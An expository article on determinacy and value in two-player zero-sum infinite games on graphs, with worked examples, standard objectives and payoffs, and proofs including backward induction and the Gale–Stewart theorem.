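# Determinacy and the value of zero-sum infinite games with complementary objectives

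## Plays, strategies and opposed objectives

An infinite game is one that two players continue forever, so the outcome depends on the endless sequence of positions. The game is zero-sum when the players' aims are exactly opposed. Either one player wins and the other loses, or one pays the other an amount that depends on the sequence. The theory studies what each player can guarantee, however the opponent plays. A win-or-lose game is *determined* if one of the players can force a win. A game with payoffs has a *value* if there is a number such that one player can guarantee receiving at least that much, and the other can guarantee paying at most that much, up to an arbitrarily small error.

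Set theorists and computer scientists both study these games. In set theory, the winning condition is an abstract set of sequences, and nothing needs to be computable from it. Computer scientists want an algorithm that finds the winner and a program that carries out the winning strategy. Thomas (2002), in *Infinite Games and Verification*, traces this second approach to work by Church, Büchi, McNaughton and Rabin about forty years earlier. In computer science, one player is typically a machine and the other its environment. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a hydroelectric dam, where a controller decides when to release water and when to supply power, and an adversary chooses the weather and the requests from the grid. A real dam does not run forever, but the requirement to meet every request sets no limit on the number of requests, so it is simpler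 to model the play as infinite than to assume an end date.

### A game on four states

A game graph consists of states and arrows between them, with each state owned by player 1 or player 2. The players share one token. The owner of the token's current state chooses which outgoing arrow it follows, and the other player sees the choice. Every state must have at least one outgoing arrow so that the token can always move.

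*Computer aided synthesis* (Bruyère, 2017) gives a small example with four states, here called A, B, C and D. The token starts on A, which Player 1 owns, and she can move it to B or C. Player 2 owns B and can move the token back to A or on to D. C and D each have only one outgoing arrow, which leads back to the same state, so the token stays there once it arrives.

A *play* is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows, and a *history* is a finite beginning of a play. In every play from A, the token either moves back and forth between A and B forever or eventually enters C or D and stays there.

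A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's next move after every history that ends in one of that player's states. The move may depend on the whole history. In one of Bruyère's examples, player 1 goes to B on the first visit to A and to C on any later visit, so she must remember whether she has visited A before. Bruyère gives player 2 the strategy "from B, always go to D", which is *positional*, or memoryless, because it depends only on the current state. Together, these strategies produce the play A, B, D, D, D and so on. If player 2 switches to "from B, always go back to A" and player 1 keeps the same strategy, the play is A, B, A, C, C, C and so on.

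Two strategies always fix exactly one play. Both players know the starting state. Suppose the two strategies have settled the first *n* states. The last of these has one owner, whose strategy names one next state for precisely this history, so *n* + 1 states are settled, and the argument never runs out because every state has a way on. (It does depend on strategies without dice and on players who take turns. If the players toss coins, two strategies yield only a probability for each set of plays.)

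Even with only four states, each player has infinitely many strategies, but all the results can be listed. Player 1's strategy affects the result only through *m*, the number of the visit to A on which she first moves to C, with *m* = ∞ if she never does. Player 2's strategy affects it only through *n*, the number of the visit to B on which he first moves to D, with *n* = ∞ if he never does. The token visits A and B alternately, starting with A, until a player moves it to C or D. If *m* is finite and *m* ≤ *n*, the token ends in C. If *n* < *m*, it ends in D. If both are infinite, it alternates between A and B forever.

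### Two ways of being opposed

The simplest way to specify player 1's goal is with a set of plays, called her *objective*. She wins if the play belongs to this set. Player 2's objective is the complement, so every play has exactly one winner.

The other way is a *payoff function*, a function *f* that gives each play a real number, or plus or minus infinity. Player 1 tries to maximize this number and player 2 tries to minimize it. In the four-state game, one could assign payoff 0 to circling, 1 to ending in C and 2 to ending in D, which matches the order of preference that Bruyère gives player 1. She prefers D, but only player 2 can move the token there. The *lower value* of the starting state is what she can guarantee against every strategy of his, and its *upper value* is what he can hold her down to.

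The name "zero-sum" comes from the payoff version. Minimising *f* is the same as maximising −*f*, so player 2 in effect has payoff −*f*, and the two payoffs sum to zero (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, *Games on Graphs*, 2023). When a payoff is infinite, the sum is undefined, but the players still rank all plays in opposite orders. Win-or-lose games are also called zero-sum because each play has exactly one winner, as *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* (2012) explains. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the scores again sum to zero. Chess is zero-sum too, but because it allows draws, it needs a payoff function with the values 1, 0 and −1 and can't be described by a single objective and its complement.

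### The standard objectives

Several objectives recur throughout the literature, and two of them depend on whether the token ever enters a given set of states. In a *reachability* game, player 1 wins if the token enters a target set at least once. In a *safety* game, she wins if it never enters a set of bad states, just as the dam's controller wins if the reservoir never floods. The two objectives are complementary, so when player 1 wants to reach a target set, player 2 has the safety objective of keeping the token out of it.

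The other objectives depend only on what happens infinitely often, so changing a finite beginning of a play does not affect who wins. A *Büchi* objective requires the token to visit a target set infinitely often. With A as the target in the four-state game, player 1 wins the circling play and loses every play that ends in C or D. The complementary objective, co-Büchi, allows only finitely many visits to the target set.

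For a *parity* objective, each state has a whole number called its priority. Player 1 wins if the highest priority that recurs infinitely often is even, and player 2 wins if it is odd. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate the rule with two sequences of priorities. One begins 1, 2, 4, 7, 5, 7, 5 and then alternates between 3 and 6 forever. The 7 appears only twice, so the highest recurring priority is 6 and player 1 wins. The other sequence also contains a 4 and a 7 but ends in 3s forever, so player 2 wins. If A, B, C and D have priorities 1, 2, 3 and 4, player 1 wins by circling or by ending in D, but not by ending in C.

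Büchi objectives are parity objectives that use only the priorities 1 and 2. The complement of a parity objective is also a parity objective, since adding one to every priority swaps even and odd. Some authors let the lowest recurring priority decide, and renumbering converts one convention into the other. Parity objectives are important because they can express every *ω-regular* objective, meaning any condition that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can recognise. According to *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011), these include all the specifications commonly used in program verification.

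### The standard payoffs

The usual payoffs are defined using a weight on each arrow, so a play yields an infinite sequence of numbers. The sum of these numbers may not converge, so the three payoffs below each evaluate the sequence in a different way.

- The *discounted sum* multiplies the weights by 1, λ, λ², λ³ and so on before adding, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. If the weights are bounded, the sum always converges.
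- The *mean payoff* is the long-run average weight per move.
- The *total payoff* is the highest level to which the running total keeps returning, or more exactly the limit superior of the running totals.

In the four-state game, if the arrow from A to B has weight 2 and the arrow back has weight −2, a token that starts at A and circles forever produces the weights 2, −2, 2, −2, …. With λ = ½, the discounted sum is 2 − 1 + ½ − ¼ + … = 2/(1 + ½) = 4/3. The average tends to 0. The running totals are 2, 0, 2, 0, …, so the total payoff is 2. The table also gives the payoffs for the same circle entered at B and for a circle with weights 3 and −1.

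| Weights along the play | Discounted sum, λ = ½ | Mean payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2, 2, −2, … | 4/3 | 0 | 2 |
| −2, 2, −2, 2, … | −4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, −1, 3, −1, … | 10/3 | 1 | +∞ |

Entering the cycle at a different point changes the discounted sum and the total payoff but not the mean payoff. Early moves have the most weight in a discounted sum and no effect on the mean payoff.

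The total payoff is mainly useful for comparing plays that both have mean payoff 0. Bertrand and colleagues say that the total is finite exactly when the mean is 0, which holds for plays that end in a repeating cycle but not for every play. For example, if moves 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on have weight 1 and all other moves have weight 0, the total after *n* moves is about √*n*, so the average tends to 0 while the total grows without bound.

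The average need not converge. If the weights are 1 for one move, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on in blocks that double in length, the average swings forever between about 2/3 and about 1/3. The payoff must therefore be defined as either the upper or the lower limit of the averages, and *Games on Graphs* usually uses the lower.

### How soon can an observer name the winner?

Someone who watches the token and knows the objective may want to announce the winner as soon as she is certain. How long she has to wait is a measure of how complicated the objective is, and set theorists have built a classification on this measure.

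In a reachability game, player 1 wins as soon as the token enters the target. The set of winning plays is therefore *open*, which means that it contains exactly the plays that begin with a history from some family. Conversely, Bouyer, Le Roux and Thomasset (2021), in *Finite-memory strategies in two-player infinite games*, observe that games with an open winning set amount to reachability games in which the target is the family of histories.

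A set is *closed* if its complement is open, and safety objectives are closed. The observer can announce that player 1 has lost as soon as the token enters a bad state, but may have to watch forever to be sure that player 1 has won. *Finitary languages* (2011) gives an equivalent test: a set is closed if it contains every infinite sequence whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of sequences in the set.

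Grädel, Kaiser and Ganzow (2009), in *Logic and Games*, give an example with infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The sequences that contain a 1 form an open set. Its complement, which contains only the sequence of all 0s, is closed but not open, because a 1 can still follow any finite number of 0s.

If a winning set is both open and closed, the winner of every play is decided after finitely many moves. If the players also have only finitely many choices at each move, a single bound on the number of moves works for all plays. Without such a bound, the histories that leave the winner undecided would form an infinite tree with finite branching. By Kőnig's lemma, this tree would contain an infinite path, which would be a play whose winner is never decided, a contradiction. With infinitely many choices, there may be no such bound. For example, if player 1 begins by naming a natural number *k* and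 the move *k* steps later decides the game, every play is decided after finitely many moves, but *k* can be arbitrarily large.

Büchi objectives are in general neither open nor closed. Consider the set of sequences with infinitely many 1s. It is not open, because any finite beginning can be followed by only 0s, so none guarantees membership. It is not closed, because every beginning of the all-0 sequence can continue into a member, yet the all-0 sequence is not one. The observer may therefore never be able to tell whether a sequence belongs to the set. For each *n*, however, the sequences with at least *n* 1s form an open set, and a sequence has infinitely many 1s exactly when it belongs to all of these sets. A Büchi objective is therefore a countable intersection of open sets, and its complement, a co-Büchi objective, is a countable union of closed sets.

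The *Borel sets* form the smallest collection that contains the open sets, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable family of its members. The Borel hierarchy arranges them in infinitely many levels, with the open and closed sets on the first level and the two kinds of set from the last paragraph on the second. Player 1 wins a parity game if, for some even priority *p*, the token visits states of priority *p* infinitely often and states of higher priority only finitely often. With finitely many priorities, this condition is a finite combination of Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. *An Effective Property of ω-Rational Functions* (2018) notes that the same is true of every ω-regular objective, so all of them are Borel sets on the third level or below.

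## What a player can guarantee: the value of a state

A player who does not know what the opponent will do can judge a strategy by the worst play it allows. In the earlier four-state game, the payoff is 0 for circling, 1 for ending in C and 2 for ending in D. The table gives the payoffs when player 1 moves to C on her *m*-th visit to A and player 2 moves to D on his *n*-th visit to B, where *m* or *n* is ∞ if that player never makes the move.

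| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 | *n* = ∞ | Lowest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *m* = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *m* = 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *m* = ∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest in the column | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 with any finite *m*. If she waits forever for player 2 to move to D, she risks getting 0, because he may circle forever too. Her best guarantee is therefore 1. Player 2 risks a payoff of 2 if he ever plans to move to D, but he can hold her to at most 1 by always going back to A, so the value of A is 1.

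### From one strategy to the value

For a fixed starting state, *f*(σ, τ) is the payoff when player 1 uses strategy σ and player 2 uses strategy τ. The worst outcome of σ is defined as the infimum of *f*(σ, τ) over all τ, the largest number that none of these payoffs falls below. There may be no minimum, because player 2 may have infinitely many replies with lower and lower payoffs and no lowest one. Vervoort (1996), in *Blackwell Games*, calls this infimum the value of the strategy.

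Player 1 wants a strategy whose worst outcome is as high as possible. The supremum of the worst outcomes over all her strategies is the lower value:

lower value = sup over σ of inf over τ of *f*(σ, τ).

Player 2 reasons in the same way with the signs reversed. The worst that can happen to him with τ is the supremum of *f*(σ, τ) over all σ, and he wants this number to be as low as possible:

upper value = inf over τ of sup over σ of *f*(σ, τ).

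If the two are equal, the common number is the value of the state. In the four-state game, C has value 1 and D has value 2, since the token cannot leave them. B has value 1, because player 2 can keep sending the token back to A. The definitions also cover games with chance. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two formulas, but replaces *f*(σ, τ) with the probability that the play satisfies player 1's objective.

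### Why the lower value never exceeds the upper

Take any strategy σ of player 1 and any strategy τ of player 2. The worst outcome of σ is at most *f*(σ, τ), because τ is one of the replies that the infimum ranges over. The best that player 1 can do against τ is at least *f*(σ, τ), because σ is one of the strategies that the supremum ranges over. Hence

inf over τ′ of *f*(σ, τ′) ≤ *f*(σ, τ) ≤ sup over σ′ of *f*(σ′, τ).

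The left end depends only on σ and the right end only on τ, so the inequality still holds when we take the supremum of the left ends over σ and the infimum of the right ends over τ. These are the lower and upper values, so the lower value is at most the upper value.

The proof uses no properties of games, and Bertrand and colleagues state the inequality for any function of two arguments with real or infinite values. An exercise in *Matrix Two-Person Games* applies it to ten thousand bankers standing in a square of 100 rows and 100 columns. Javier is the poorest of the bankers who are the richest in their row, and Raoul is the richest of the bankers who are the poorest in their column. The banker in Javier's row and Raoul's column has at most as much money as Javier and at least as much as Raoul, so Raoul cannot be richer than Javier.

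### Who must commit first

The order of the supremum and infimum determines who has to commit first. In the lower value, player 1 picks σ before the infimum runs over τ, so player 2's reply may depend on her choice. Vervoort quotes the statistician David Blackwell, who pictured a strategy as the instructions an absent chess player gives a deputy. The deputy follows them exactly and cannot decide anything, so they must cover every position that could arise. If player 1 writes such instructions and player 2 reads them before writing his own, the most she can be sure of is the lower value, up to an arbitrarily small error. If he writes first and she reads his instructions, she can get the upper value, again up to a small error.

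The inequality therefore means that writing second is never a disadvantage. When a state has a value, writing second is not an advantage either. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) describes the value as an amount that each player can secure on average even if the opponent knows their strategy.

The same difference appears in the order of the quantifiers. If the lower value is above *x*, some σ gives a payoff above *x* against every τ. If the upper value is above *x*, then for every τ some σ gives a payoff above *x*, but the choice of σ may depend on τ, so there may be no single σ that works against every τ.

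In a turn-based game, committing to a strategy exposes a player less than it may seem. Her strategy is a rule for all histories, so it already responds to every move that player 2 makes. It cannot respond to his plan for histories that have not yet arisen. Donald Martin proved that all turn-based games with bounded Borel payoffs have values, so she loses nothing by this limitation in those games.

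### Matching pennies without coins to toss

This disadvantage is easy to see when both players move at once. In the version of matching pennies in *Dicey Games* (2026), Ada and the Devil each say "Heads" or "Tails" at the same time. Ada wins if they agree, and the Devil wins if they don't. A win for Ada counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The game becomes infinite if the token moves to a "won" or "lost" state after the only round and stays there forever.

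If neither player may use chance, each has only two strategies, "Heads" and "Tails". Whichever Ada chooses, she scores 0 if the Devil says the other word, so the lower value is 0. Each of the Devil's strategies lets Ada score 1 by saying the same word, so the upper value is 1. This gap is the largest possible when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

These two numbers are also the values of two games in which the players speak in turn. The value is 0 if Ada speaks first, because the Devil hears her and disagrees, and 1 if he speaks first, because she hears him and agrees. The simultaneous game lies between these two, and it has no value if the players can't choose at random. If they can, *Dicey Games* gives the value as 1/2.

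Vervoort uses scissors, paper and stone to make the same point. Every fixed throw loses to some other throw, whichever player makes it. If a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1.

### Values that add up to 1, or to 0

Many computer scientists give each player a separate value, the best guarantee that player has for their own objective, instead of using a lower and an upper value. In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger define player 1's value as the sup inf of the probability of her objective, and player 2's value as the sup inf of the probability of his, with the roles exchanged. They call a zero-sum game determinate if the two values sum to 1 at every state.

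This agrees with the equality of lower and upper value. Let *P*(σ, τ) be the probability that the play falls into player 1's objective. Player 2's objective is the complement, so its probability is 1 − *P*(σ, τ). If he uses τ, the least this can be is

inf over σ of (1 − *P*(σ, τ)) = 1 − sup over σ of *P*(σ, τ).

His value is the supremum of this over τ. Taking the supremum of "1 minus something" gives 1 minus the infimum of that something, so

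player 2's value = 1 − inf over τ of sup over σ of *P*(σ, τ) = 1 − upper value.

Player 1's value is the lower value. The sum of the two players' values is therefore

1 − (upper value − lower value).

The probabilities of winning that the two players can guarantee add up to at most 1. The sum falls short of 1 by the gap between sup inf and inf sup, so it equals 1 exactly when they agree. If the players of matching pennies cannot randomize, neither can guarantee a probability of winning above 0. The lower value (sup inf) is 0 and the upper value (inf sup) is 1, so the gap is 1 and the sum is 0.

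The calculation for payoffs is the same with 0 in place of 1. Player 2 receives −*f*, and the best he can guarantee himself is

sup over τ of inf over σ of −*f*(σ, τ) = −(inf over τ of sup over σ of *f*(σ, τ)) = −upper value.

The two players' guarantees sum to the lower value minus the upper value. If both numbers are finite, this is 0 exactly when they are equal. (If the value is +∞, player 2's guarantee is −∞ and the sum has no meaning, so it is safer to compare lower and upper value directly.)

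The payoff identity for win-or-lose games also follows from the probability identity by changing the scores. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 turns a probability *p* of winning into an average score of 2*p* − 1. Vervoort lists the rule that if every payoff is multiplied by a number *a* ≥ 0 and increased by *c*, the lower and upper values change in the same way. Two values that summed to 1 therefore now sum to 2 · 1 − 2 = 0, and if they summed to less than 1, the new sum falls short of 0 by twice as much.

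The sum-to-0 form needs payoffs that are exact negatives of each other, and long-run averages don't always satisfy this if both players use the lower limit. In the earlier sequence of weights in blocks of doubling length, player 1's averages swing forever between about 2/3 and 1/3, so player 1 receives 1/3 under the lower limit. Player 2's averages swing between about −2/3 and −1/3, so he would receive −2/3, and the payoffs would sum to −1/3. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2008), in *Stochastic Limit-Average Games are in EXPTIME*, therefore give player 1 the lower limit and player 2 the upper limit, which is −1/3 here. With these payoffs, the two values sum to 0 at every state of the finite games they study, by a theorem of Mertens and Neyman.

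### Games with no chance: only 0 and 1

In a win-or-lose game where neither the players nor the rules use chance, two strategies determine a single play, which player 1 either wins or loses, so every *f*(σ, τ) is 1 or 0. The worst outcome of σ is 1 if σ wins against every reply and 0 otherwise. The lower value is therefore 1 if player 1 has a winning strategy and 0 otherwise. Similarly, the upper value is 0 if player 2 has a winning strategy and 1 otherwise.

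Three combinations are possible:

- Lower and upper value are both 1, and player 1 has a winning strategy.
- Lower and upper value are both 0, and player 2 has a winning strategy.
- The lower value is 0, the upper value is 1, and neither player has a winning strategy.

The inequality rules out a lower value of 1 with an upper value of 0. In that case both players would have winning strategies, and the play those strategies produce would belong to both player 1's objective and its complement.

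So, for these games, "the state has a value" and "the game is determined from this state" mean the same thing, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 is impossible. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018) note in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* that each player's value is 0 or 1 in turn-based games with ω-regular objectives and no chance. The third case, where neither player can guarantee a win, never arises in those games, but it does arise in matching pennies when the players can't randomize.

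### Optimal and ε-optimal strategies

A strategy of player 1 is *optimal* from a state if its worst outcome equals the value. For ε > 0, it is *ε-optimal* if its worst outcome is at least the value minus ε. A strategy of player 2 is optimal if it holds player 1 to at most the value, and ε-optimal if it holds player 1 to at most the value plus ε.

If the value is finite, both players have an ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0. Otherwise, no strategy would guarantee more than the value minus ε for some ε, and the supremum would be at most the value minus ε. If the value is +∞, a finite error makes no sense, but for every number *N* player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least *N*.

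An optimal strategy need not be the best strategy against a weak opponent. In the four-state game, every finite *m* is optimal because it guarantees 1. But *m* = 2 does at least as well as *m* = 1 against every strategy of player 2, and does better against *n* = 1, where it yields 2. In the same way, each finite *m* is improved on by *m* + 1. The limit, *m* = ∞, is not optimal because it can end in 0, so there is no best optimal strategy.

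If player 1's lower value in a win-or-lose game is 0, all her strategies achieve it and are therefore technically optimal. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this by defining a strategy for such a game as optimal if it wins from every state from which the player can win.

Some authors state the same facts in terms of equilibrium. *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan, 2009) defines an ε-equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Let *c* be the payoff from such a pair in a zero-sum game. Player 1 cannot get more than *c* + ε against player 2's strategy, so the upper value is at most *c* + ε. Player 2 cannot reduce the payoff below *c* − ε against player 1's strategy, so the lower value is at least *c* − ε. The two values therefore differ by at most 2ε, and they are equal if an ε-equilibrium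 exists for every ε > 0. Conversely, two strategies that are each ε/2-optimal form an ε-equilibrium.

### A loop that player 1 should leave as late as possible

A single state with a loop shows why the definition of ε-optimal is needed. Player 1 owns the state, and in every round she may stay or leave for a state from which the token never returns. If she leaves after *n* rounds in the loop, the payoff is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1). If she stays forever, it is 0. Player 2 has no moves, so the lower and upper values both equal the supremum of the payoffs Player 1 can obtain, which is 1, but no strategy attains it.

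| Rounds before leaving | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

She can get a payoff as close to 1 as she likes, so the value is 1. No strategy attains it, because leaving after *n* + 1 rounds is always better than leaving after *n*, and never leaving gives 0. A strategy is ε-optimal exactly when it leaves after at least 1/ε − 1 rounds, so leaving after 99 rounds gets her within 0.01 of the value.

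The player has no optimal strategy because the payoff jumps at the endless play. The later she leaves, the longer her play agrees with the endless play and the closer her payoff gets to 1, yet the endless play pays 0. If staying forever paid 1 instead, "always stay" would be optimal. Randomizing cannot help her reach 1, because every play pays less than 1 and so does any average over plays.

Player 1 needs memory here too, unless she chooses at random. A positional strategy does the same thing every time the token is in the loop, so there are only two such strategies without chance, "always leave" and "always stay". Both give a payoff of 0, although the value is 1. To come within 0.01 of the value, she has to count to 99. If she instead leaves with probability 1/1000 in every round, her average payoff is about 0.993, and smaller probabilities bring it closer to 1.

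An ε-optimal strategy may play badly after histories that it never produces itself. For example, "leave after exactly 99 rounds, and otherwise stay" and "leave as soon as 99 rounds have passed" produce the same play from the start. But if the token is somehow still in the loop after 150 rounds, the first rule keeps it there forever for a payoff of 0, while the second makes it leave at once for a payoff of more than 0.99. *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) calls a strategy ε-subgame-perfect if it remains ε-optimal however the play has begun.

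The payoff in this example depends on how long player 1 waits, but a game with a win-or-lose objective can also have an unattained value. Kiefer and colleagues discuss a three-state reachability game, with simultaneous moves and random choice, in which player 1 can reach her target with any probability below 1 but has no optimal strategy.

### Translating between authors

The literature uses "value" and "determined" in several senses, so when reading a definition it is safest to check which player wants the payoff to be high and which player's strategy comes first in the formula. The definitions in *Some Game Theoretic Remarks on Two-Player Generalized Cops and Robbers Games* (2020) are easy to misread because the payoff is a time that player 1 wants to keep short. The lower value is again a sup inf, but the supremum runs over player 2's strategies, so the lower value is player 2's guarantee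 and the upper value is player 1's.

| Source | Who wants a high number | Player 1's guarantee | What a game with equal guarantees is called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vervoort | player 1 | lower value | determined |
| Bertrand and colleagues | player 1, as "Max" | Max's value | determined |
| Kiefer and colleagues | player 1, as "Max" | lower value | the value exists |
| Chatterjee and Henzinger | each player, for their own objective | value, optimal value or sup-inf value | determinate; the values sum to 1 |
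| Chatterjee and Piterman | each player, for their own objective | value | determined; the values sum to 1 |
| *Some Game Theoretic Remarks on Two-Player Generalized Cops and Robbers Games* | player 2 | upper value | the game has a value |

Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan measure the value after a history in the payoff of the player whose turn it is. In a zero-sum game, the sign therefore flips when the turn passes, so a position worth 3 to player 1 has value −3 if player 2 is about to move. They also write max and min where others write sup and inf. This is correct in their setting because they first reduce the payoffs to finitely many numbers, and a finite set always has a maximum and a minimum. It would be wrong in the loop, where the payoffs have a supremum of 1 but no maximum.

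Definitions of an optimal strategy also differ for games with no value. Vervoort compares player 1's strategy with the lower value and player 2's with the upper value, so both players can have optimal strategies in matching pennies without randomization, although neither strategy guarantees anything. Kiefer and colleagues define optimality by the value and assume conditions under which the value exists.

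## Win-or-lose games: when one player can force a win

A win-or-lose game is determined if one player has a winning strategy, meaning one that wins against every strategy of the opponent (Martin 2020, *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games*). It is easy to prove that at most one player can force a win, and hard to prove that at least one can.

The players can't both have winning strategies, because the play those strategies produce would have two winners. It is harder to show that at least one player has a winning strategy, and for some objectives neither does.

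### One reply for each strategy, or one for all

The hard step can look just as obvious. If player 1 can't force a win, it seems that player 2 must be able to stop her. But the two statements mean different things:

- Player 1 has no winning strategy: for every strategy σ of player 1, some strategy τ of player 2 beats σ.
- Player 2 has a winning strategy: a single strategy τ of player 2 beats every σ.

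As with the lower and upper values, the difference is whether τ may depend on σ. Muskalla (2019) warns in *Games with perfect information* that a game can therefore have no winner even though every play has one.

### Games with a last move that matters

The two statements are equivalent if the winner is always decided after some fixed number *N* of moves. Such a game can still be treated as infinite, because the token can stay in a final state forever.

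The proof uses *backward induction*. We first label every history of *N* moves with the number of the player who has won. We then label the histories of *N* − 1 moves. If it is player 1's turn, the label is 1 if at least one of her moves leads to a history with label 1, and otherwise 2. If it is player 2's turn, the label is 2 if at least one of his moves leads to a history with label 2, and otherwise 1. We continue with the histories of *N* − 2 moves, and so on back to the starting state.

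Suppose the starting state has label 1. At any history with label 1 where it is player 1's turn, she has a move to another history with label 1. If it is player 2's turn, all his moves lead to histories with label 1, because otherwise the current history would have label 2. So if player 1 always moves to a history with label 1, the history after *N* moves has label 1, and she has won. If the starting state has label 2, the same argument gives player 2 a winning strategy.

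*Unbeatable Strategies* (Khomskii, 2013) proves the theorem in logical notation. Player 1 has a winning strategy if there is a first move for her such that for every reply there is a second move, and so on, such that she wins. If this is false, the "not" can be moved inwards past every quantifier, turning each "there is" into "for every" and vice versa. The result is that player 2 has a winning strategy. Each move may have infinitely many options, but the number of moves must be bounded so that there is a last quantifier for the "not" to pass.

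Muskalla illustrates the labelling with Nim. Players take turns removing one or more coins from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The table works up to a game that starts with piles of 2, 2 and 1 and lasts at most five moves.

| Piles | Player about to move | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | has lost | the opponent took the last coin |
| 1, or 2 | wins | takes the whole pile |
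| 1, 1 | loses | has to leave a single pile |
| 2, 1 | wins | leaves 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | wins | leaves 1, 1 |
| 2, 2 | loses | has to leave 2, 1 or a single pile |
| 2, 1, 1 | wins | leaves 1, 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | wins | leaves 2, 2 |

The first player can therefore force a win, but only by taking the single coin, since no other move leaves a losing position. In Muskalla's sample play she instead takes a whole pile of two, and wins only because the second player then takes the other pile of two. If he had taken one coin from it, he would have left 1, 1 and won.

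### Chess, Hex and what Zermelo proved

Chess has draws, so it is not a win-or-lose game, but Khomskii turns it into two such games by counting a draw as a win for Black in one and for White in the other. The rule that a threefold repetition is a draw bounds the number of moves, so both games are determined. A player who has a winning strategy even when draws count for the opponent can force a win in real chess. If neither player has such a strategy, each can force at least a draw. The theorem does not establish which case holds, and Khomskii considers a search through all possible games infeasible.

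In Hex, it is easy to prove which player can force a win, but the proof doesn't show how. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. White, who begins, tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and Black the left edge to the right. Mycielski (1992), in *Games with Perfect Information*, outlines a proof that exactly one player has succeeded when the board is full, so one player has a winning strategy. If it were Black, White could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow Black's strategy as if moving second. The extra stone can't hurt, so both players would have winning strategies, which is impossible. The winning strategy therefore belongs to White, and Mycielski lists finding a useful description of it as an open problem.

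Many textbooks credit both the theorem on finite games and backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. Mycielski also credits him with the theorem. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997), Schwalbe and Walker translated the article and found no backward induction in it. They think John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern were the first to use backward induction in a proof, in 1944.

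Zermelo assumed finitely many positions but no stopping rule, so a game could go on forever, which he counted as a draw. He described a forced win for White as a set of continuations that each end in a win for White within *r* moves. Wherever Black could make a different move in one of them, the set also contains a continuation that starts the same way and then has that move. If no such set exists for any *r*, White can at best draw. If White can't put off defeat forever either, Black can force a win.

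Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes, and claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. If a position came up twice, he argued, White could have played the first time as she did the second and won sooner. Dénes König objected that Black need not play the same way both times. László Kalmár completed the proof in 1928–29, and his version also covers games with infinitely many positions.

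### The Gale–Stewart theorem

Backward induction has no fixed last move to start from if the number of moves is unbounded. Khomskii describes a board on which player 1 first moves a chip to a junction, and player 2 then chooses one of infinitely many corridors. They take turns moving the chip one step forward, and whoever can't move loses. The corridors get longer and longer, but each has a length that leaves player 2 unable to move at the end, so player 1 always wins. Player 2 can still make the game last as many moves as he likes by choosing a long enough corridor.

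In *Infinite Games with Perfect Information* (1953), David Gale and Frank Stewart proved that a win-or-lose game is determined if player 1's objective is open or closed. According to the slides *Infinite Games*, Stanisław Ulam had asked in the 1930s for which objectives each player has a winning strategy.

Let player 1's objective be closed. Call a history *lost* for player 1 if player 2 has a winning strategy from there on. If the starting state is lost, player 2 has a winning strategy, so the game is determined. If it is not lost, we can prove in three steps that player 1 has a winning strategy.

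**Player 1 can avoid lost histories on her own turn.** Suppose it is her turn at a history that is not lost. If all her moves led to lost histories, player 2 would have a winning strategy after each of them. He could then win from the present history by waiting for her move and using the strategy for that move, so the present history would be lost, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, at least one of her moves leads to a history that is not lost.

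Player 2 can't move from a history that is not lost for player 1 to one that is. If he could, he would have a winning strategy from the earlier history, which is to make that move and then follow his winning strategy from the lost history. The earlier history would therefore already be lost.

**In a closed game, player 1 wins by avoiding lost histories.** Suppose she always moves to a history that is not lost. By the first two steps, no history in the resulting play is lost. If she lost the play, then, because player 2's objective is open, the play would have a finite beginning after which he wins whatever happens. Any strategy of his would win from there, so that history would be lost, which is a contradiction.

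If player 1's objective is open, player 2's is closed, and the same proof works with the players exchanged. Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, observes that the argument is essentially the one for finite games. In both cases, the player's strategy is never to move to a position where the opponent can force a win. In the infinite game, a player who follows this strategy forever wins because their objective is closed.

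The Gale–Stewart theorem also applies to games that can go on forever without a decision. In one of Khomskii's examples, the players take turns naming numbers, and the first to name 5 loses. If endless plays count as wins for player 2, player 1's objective is open, and player 2 wins by never naming 5. If they count as wins for player 1, she wins in the same way. So each player can avoid losing, and neither can force a win. Applying the theorem twice like this shows that every such game has the same three possibilities as chess: player 1 can force a win, player 2 can force a win, or both can avoid losing.

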